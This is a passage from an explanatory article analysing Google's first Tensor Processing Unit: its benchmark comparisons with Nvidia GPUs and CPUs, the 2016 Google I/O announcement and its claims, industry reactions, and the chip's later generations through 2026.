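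CNNs largely avoid the bottleneck because they use the same weights on many parts of each input. CNN0 ran in batches of only 8 but used each weight 2,888 times per batch, or 361 times per input. A Go board has 19 × 19 = 361 points, so CNN0 is almost certainly AlphaGo. CNN0 ran at 86 trillion operations per second, close to the chip's peak of 92 trillion, and was 25.4 times as fast as on a K80 processor. If AlphaGo Fan's 176 GPUs were about as fast as K80 processors, AlphaGo Lee's 48 TPUs could evaluate positions roughly seven times as fast, which supports Jouppi's claim about faster thinking.

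CNN1 ran more slowly, at 14.1 trillion operations per second. Some of its layers were too small to fill the grid, so about half the multipliers had no useful weights even when the grid was active. Four other layers worked like those of an MLP, and the chip spent much of its time on them waiting for memory. The engineers knew of software changes that could help, but CNN1 ran 71 times as fast as it did on the CPU, and its developers were "already very happy".

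The TPU could be useful even when most of its grid of multipliers was idle. On MLP0, it performed 12.3 trillion operations per second, only 13% of its peak but more than four times the peak of a K80 processor. Because 8-bit multipliers are small and use little energy, leaving most of them idle wasted little.

### Was the comparison fair?

Nvidia complained that Google had compared the TPU with an old GPU. Hexus reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded on the company's blog and agreed with Google that AI needed accelerators. Nvidia preferred a comparison with its newer P40, which supports 8-bit arithmetic. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google’s TPU*, Nvidia claimed that the P40 was up to 26 times as fast as the K80, and Nvidia's chart showed the P40 running inference about twice as fast as the TPU.

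The P40 is also rated at 250 watts, compared with 75 for the TPU, so even on Nvidia's figures the TPU did about 1.7 times as much work per watt. This lead is much smaller than the 14 times or more in Google's tests. Nvidia's smaller P4, also rated at 75 watts, had a little less than half the P40's speed, which would put it just behind the TPU.

Jouppi and colleagues replied that the P40 was unavailable in early 2015, when Google was deploying the TPU. The K80 dates from about the same time as the TPU. *A Domain-Specific Architecture for Deep Neural Networks* adds that cloud companies took between 5 and 25 months to offer new Nvidia GPUs after Nvidia announced them. It also rules out the P40 and Nvidia's earlier Maxwell GPUs because Google required GPUs to check their internal memory for errors, and these did not.

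These are good reasons to use the K80 to judge Google's decision, but not to judge what someone should have bought in 2017. The article also argues that a fair comparison with a newer GPU would include a newer TPU, such as one with faster memory. This argument is weaker because the P40 was a real product, while the improved TPU existed only in a performance model.

Google also ran the K80 without Boost mode, which raises the clock speed, because using it would have meant fewer cards in each server. This mattered less, because on LSTM1 Boost made the GPU 1.4 times as fast but used 1.3 times the power.

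A bigger problem with the CPU comparison is that the TPU used 8-bit integers, while the published CPU results all used floating point. Jouppi and colleagues acknowledge that they had an 8-bit CPU version of one application, which ran about 3.5 times as fast. They left it out because adapting the others would have taken significant work and a single exception would have been confusing. If all six applications had sped up as much, they write, the TPU's advantage in incremental performance per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times.

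Applying the same factor of 3.5 to the paper's other results reduces the total advantage per watt from 17–34 times to about 5–10, and the weighted speed advantage per chip from 29.2 times to about 8. The CPU would also have been nearly twice as fast as a K80 processor, which would have made it the closest to the TPU in speed, and it would have been faster than the TPU on LSTM1. These are rough estimates because the factor comes from one application, but the paper should have put the concession beside its headline figures instead of near the end.

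Google replied that it could not publish prices. It had aimed for better cost-performance, but Jouppi and colleagues write that what Google pays for chips depends on confidential negotiations. They used power as a proxy for cost because it is correlated with the total cost of owning a server. Tom's Hardware noted that a P40 could cost over $5,000 and that nobody outside Google knew the cost of a TPU.

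Power is an especially poor guide to the design cost per chip, which depends on how many chips the company builds. With a hypothetical design cost of $50 million, each chip's share would be $5,000 if Google built 10,000 chips and $500 if it built 100,000.

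## The announcement at Google I/O in May 2016

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, announced the TPU on May 18, 2016, in a few sentences near the end of the opening keynote at Google I/O, the company's annual developer conference. According to a transcript from The Singju Post, he said machine learning needed so much computing that Google had started building its own hardware. He claimed that TPUs delivered "an order of magnitude higher performance per watt" than any GPU or FPGA on the market, that Google's cloud customers could take advantage of them, and that they had powered AlphaGo in its match against Lee Sedol.

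Data Center Knowledge quoted Pichai as saying "orders of magnitude", which would mean at least a hundredfold, and reported that he was comparing the chip with CPUs and GPUs. The plural is almost certainly a mistake. TechCentral.ie's *Tensor Processing Unit could advance Moore's Law seven years into the future* (2016) and Feldman (2016), writing for the supercomputing site TOP500, both quote the singular, which means a factor of ten. The slides that Jouppi and colleagues showed at Hot Chips a year later also summarize the announcement as "10X performance/Watt".

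It is less clear what the TPU was ten times better than. Norman Jouppi's blog post of the same day gives no baseline, while a recap Google published the following week uses "a traditional computer chip". Jouppi compared it with "standard solutions you can buy today" in an email interview with TechRadar, *Google's Tensor Processing Unit explained*.

Jouppi wrote in his post that the chip came from a "stealthy project" Google had started several years earlier, and that it had been running in the company's datacenters for more than a year. SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet has developed a custom chip for running machine learning algorithms* (2016) reported that outsiders had already noticed Google recruiting chip designers in October 2015. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Google's new chip a game changer for AI?*, Jouppi also told The Wall Street Journal that Google began using the TPU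 for Street View "last April". If he meant April 2015, counting back 15 months gives January 2014, and the Hot Chips slides also date the start of the project to 2014.

Neither Pichai nor Jouppi mentioned the 2013 estimate. Jouppi wrote only that Google had wanted to see what it could accomplish with its own accelerators. But Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's technical infrastructure, told reporters at the conference that Google used TPUs for voice recognition on Android and in its cloud, according to Health Data Management's *Google using self-designed AI processors*. Voice recognition, the task behind the estimate, had therefore moved to the chip, although Hölzle did not say how much speech the chip handled. Pichai said in the keynote that one in five searches in Google's Android app in the US was by voice.

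### The seven-year claim

Jouppi compared the gain to "fast-forwarding technology about seven years into the future", or three generations of Moore's law. This is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Three doublings fall a little short of a factor of ten:

2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Jouppi's numbers are consistent enough for a rough comparison. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, which take 6.6 years at one doubling every two years and 7.8 years at his rate of three doublings every seven years.

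A bigger difficulty is that Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on a chip, while Jouppi was writing about performance per watt. For decades the two rose together because smaller transistors also used less power, but since the mid-2000s the power savings have come more slowly. A general-purpose chip would probably have needed more than seven years to become ten times as efficient through better manufacturing alone. SiliconANGLE also expected this to take more than seven years, though it wrongly described the claim as two cycles of Moore's law, which would give only a factor of four.

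TPU v1 used an older manufacturing process than the Intel CPU in Google's tests, but some readers thought Google had better manufacturing. Kevin Krewell, an analyst at Tirias Research quoted by DV Hardware, took the company to be claiming that TPUs were three process generations ahead of the competition. Jouppi explained to TechRadar that Google had not moved Moore's law forward. He meant that a specialized chip brought roughly the benefit that a general-purpose processor would get from technology three generations better.

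Competitors could specialize too, so they did not need seven years to catch up. Nvidia released the P40, which had 8-bit arithmetic, later in 2016. By Nvidia's figures, it cut the TPU's lead in performance per watt to about 1.7 times. Justin Johnson, a PhD student at Stanford, calculated a lead of 6.5 times in a post quoted in The Register's *Revealed* (2017). He used the advertised peak speeds, which the TPU seldom reached on Google's applications. By either calculation, the lead had fallen well below ten times within two years of the TPU's deployment.

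### Comparison with the 2017 figures

Pichai's tenfold gain in performance per watt is closest to the total advantage over the K80 GPU that Jouppi and colleagues published in April 2017, which compares whole servers and is 14 to 16 times. His figure is slightly lower, so he did not exaggerate the gain over that GPU. The paper's incremental figures, which exclude the host server's power, reach 29 times over the GPU and 83 times over the CPU. Its headline range of 30 to 80 times appears to combine these two maximums.

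He claimed more than Google later demonstrated, because "all commercially available" GPUs included newer ones than the K80. Feldman mentions the M4 and M40, to which Nvidia had been adding machine-learning features, but the 2017 paper includes no tests of either. The claim about FPGAs has better support. At peak speed, TPU v1 could do about 36 times as many multiplications per watt as Microsoft's Catapult. That ratio is well above ten, though Catapult multiplied wider numbers and is only one FPGA system.

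Journalists often confused these figures. IEEE Spectrum's *Google Details Tensor Chip Powers* (2017) gave 83 times as the TPU's advantage over a GPU, but that figure was its advantage over a CPU. Tom's Hardware's *Google's 'Cloud TPU' Does Both Training And Inference* (2017) reported that the TPU was up to 80 times faster than the CPU, but that figure was for performance per watt.

### What Google withheld

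Two days after the keynote, Ho (2016), in *Google's Tensor Processing Unit*, could report little beyond the fact that the chip was a processor with some kind of instruction set. Google answered most of the open questions in April 2017:

| Question | What Google disclosed in May 2016 | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | A custom ASIC on a card that fits a disk slot | April 2017: a systolic array of 65,536 multipliers |
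| How precise are its numbers? | "Reduced computational precision" | April 2017: mainly 8-bit integers |
| Can it train networks? | Nothing in the keynote or blog post | April 2017: no, inference only |
| How fast is it? | No benchmarks | April 2017: results for six applications |
| How many are there? | "Thousands" | 2024: eventually more than 100,000 |
| Who makes it? | Google declined to say | Named only in secondary histories |
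| What does it cost? | Nothing | Google has not published a figure |

Hölzle had promised a technical paper for the fall of 2016, according to SiliconANGLE, so it came about half a year late.

Jouppi gave TechRadar two examples of the chip's speed. Google's TPUs could find all the text in the Street View database in less than five days, and in Google Photos each TPU could process more than 100 million photos a day. But he gave no comparable figures for a CPU or GPU and did not say how many TPUs worked on Street View, so nobody could calculate a speedup from either example.

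Outsiders guessed some of the answers. TechRadar's *Google made its AI smarter by building its own custom chips* (2016) reported on the day of the keynote that the TPU worked with 8-bit numbers. Ho thought 16 bits likely and 8 possible. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy who attended the conference, told TechCentral.ie that the chip was "not doing the teaching or learning", and Krewell also thought Google had built it for inference. Feldman was less sure because TensorFlow, the software Google named the chip after, supported both training and inference. In January 2017, IEEE Spectrum was still only speculating that the TPU was for inference.

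This was the most important omission for anyone trying to judge the chip's effect on Nvidia, because training was where GPUs were strongest.

### A threat to chipmakers or an internal tool

Health Data Management described the TPU as a potential threat to Intel and Nvidia. Intel's main source of growth was server processors, and their biggest buyers were Google and other operators of large datacenters. Nvidia was counting on AI for much of its growth. Hölzle encouraged this view when he said that "in some sense, a GPU is too general for machine learning" and that Google might well build more specialized chips.

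Feldman wrote that the news should give Nvidia and Intel pause, but he did not expect it to upend their business yet. Even a simple custom chip typically costs tens of millions of dollars to develop, so it makes sense only for a very valuable use or for a company that can spread the cost over thousands of chips. He compared the TPU to the servers that large internet companies had begun designing for themselves instead of buying from established manufacturers. On that view, the danger to Nvidia and Intel was that their largest customers would copy Google, though smaller customers would still have to buy from them.

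Google's executives presented the chip as an addition to its other hardware. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, said there were no plans to sell it to other companies. *Google Is Attacking Enterprise from Every Angle* (Vanian, 2016) reports that Hölzle told reporters it was not meant to replace CPUs and GPUs. CIO's *Nvidia chief downplays challenge from Google's AI chip* repeats a Google engineer's remark to The Wall Street Journal that Google was "still buying literally tons of CPUs and GPUs". The engineer could not say whether it was buying a ton less than it otherwise would have. Google did not give a figure for the difference, which Nvidia's investors needed.

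Nvidia's Jensen Huang responded at the Computex trade show that the TPU was "only for inferencing", while GPUs were much better at training. He added that many companies needed inference but would never build their own chips, and that they could buy Nvidia's new Pascal GPUs. Google's paper confirmed almost a year later that the TPU was only for inference. Huang's argument was weaker as a forecast, because it assumed that Google would not build chips for training or make its chips available to others.

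Movidius, which made low-power vision chips for devices such as cameras, welcomed the news. David Moloney, its chief technology officer, told Tom's Hardware for its article *Google's Big Chip Unveil For Machine Learning* that the TPU was "highly complementary" to his company's work, since it ran in datacenters and Movidius's chip ran in devices. As a small company, Movidius also stood to benefit from the idea that GPUs were not the only way to run neural networks.

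Pichai's promise to cloud customers meant access to Google services that ran on TPUs, such as speech recognition. Customers could not rent the chips themselves in 2016, but Jouppi told The Wall Street Journal that Google hoped to offer them through its cloud eventually.

### Was Google answering Nvidia's P100?

NVIDIA (2016) had announced the Tesla P100, its first Pascal GPU for datacenters, on April 5, six weeks before the keynote. It advertised a more than twelvefold performance gain over its previous architecture. The timing suggests that the TPU announcement may have been a reply. Pichai's wording is consistent with this, because the P100 did not go on sale until June and was therefore not one of the "commercially available" GPUs he claimed the TPU beat.

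Google could not have built the TPU in response to the P100, because the TPU had been in service for about a year by then. The P100 probably does not explain the date of the announcement either, since Google I/O takes place every spring and AlphaGo's victory in March had just given the company a famous example of what the TPU could do. The two chips were also not close rivals. The P100 was attractive mainly for training, and Krewell thought Google might still want to buy it for that.

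Neither Pichai's remarks about the TPU nor Jouppi's post mentions the P100. Jouppi wrote that Google's goal was to lead the industry in machine learning and make its innovations available to customers. Pichai brought up the chip while promoting Google's cloud, and predicted that machine learning would be one of the platform's biggest differentiators. Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in that business, so it had a good reason to advertise hardware they could not buy. A year later, according to EE Times' *TPU Beat Intel, Nvidia, says Google*, Jouppi gave similar reasons for publishing the technical details, saying Google wanted to inform cloud customers and hire engineers. Nvidia's launch may have influenced the wording, but the cloud business explains the announcement better.

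### From an inference chip to a cloud business

Google had seen the limitation long before Huang pointed it out. Jouppi told Gartenberg that in late 2014, while the first TPU was being manufactured, the team realized that training was holding back the production of new models. In May 2017 Google announced a second generation that could do both training and inference, and linked up to 256 of the chips into one machine. Jeff Dean told Fortune (2017) that a group of them trained a translation system in six hours, compared with a full day on GPUs. He was comparing whole systems, so the result does not show which chip was faster. Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in early 2018, and in 2024 Gartenberg named the AI company Anthropic as one of their heavy users.

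In April 2026 Google announced an eighth generation with separate chips for training, the TPU 8t, and inference, the TPU 8i. The 8i's peak speed is about 110 times that of TPU v1, although with 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. Its memory is about 250 times as fast, which addresses the bottleneck that left most of the first chip idle. Google has also reversed Greene's position on sales. In 2026 it told investors that it would sell TPUs for use in customers' own datacenters, Gardizy reports in *Nebius, Lambda and CoreWeave Say 'No' to TPUs Amid Google's Push*. Those three cloud companies, which rent out computing power for AI, had no plans to adopt them.
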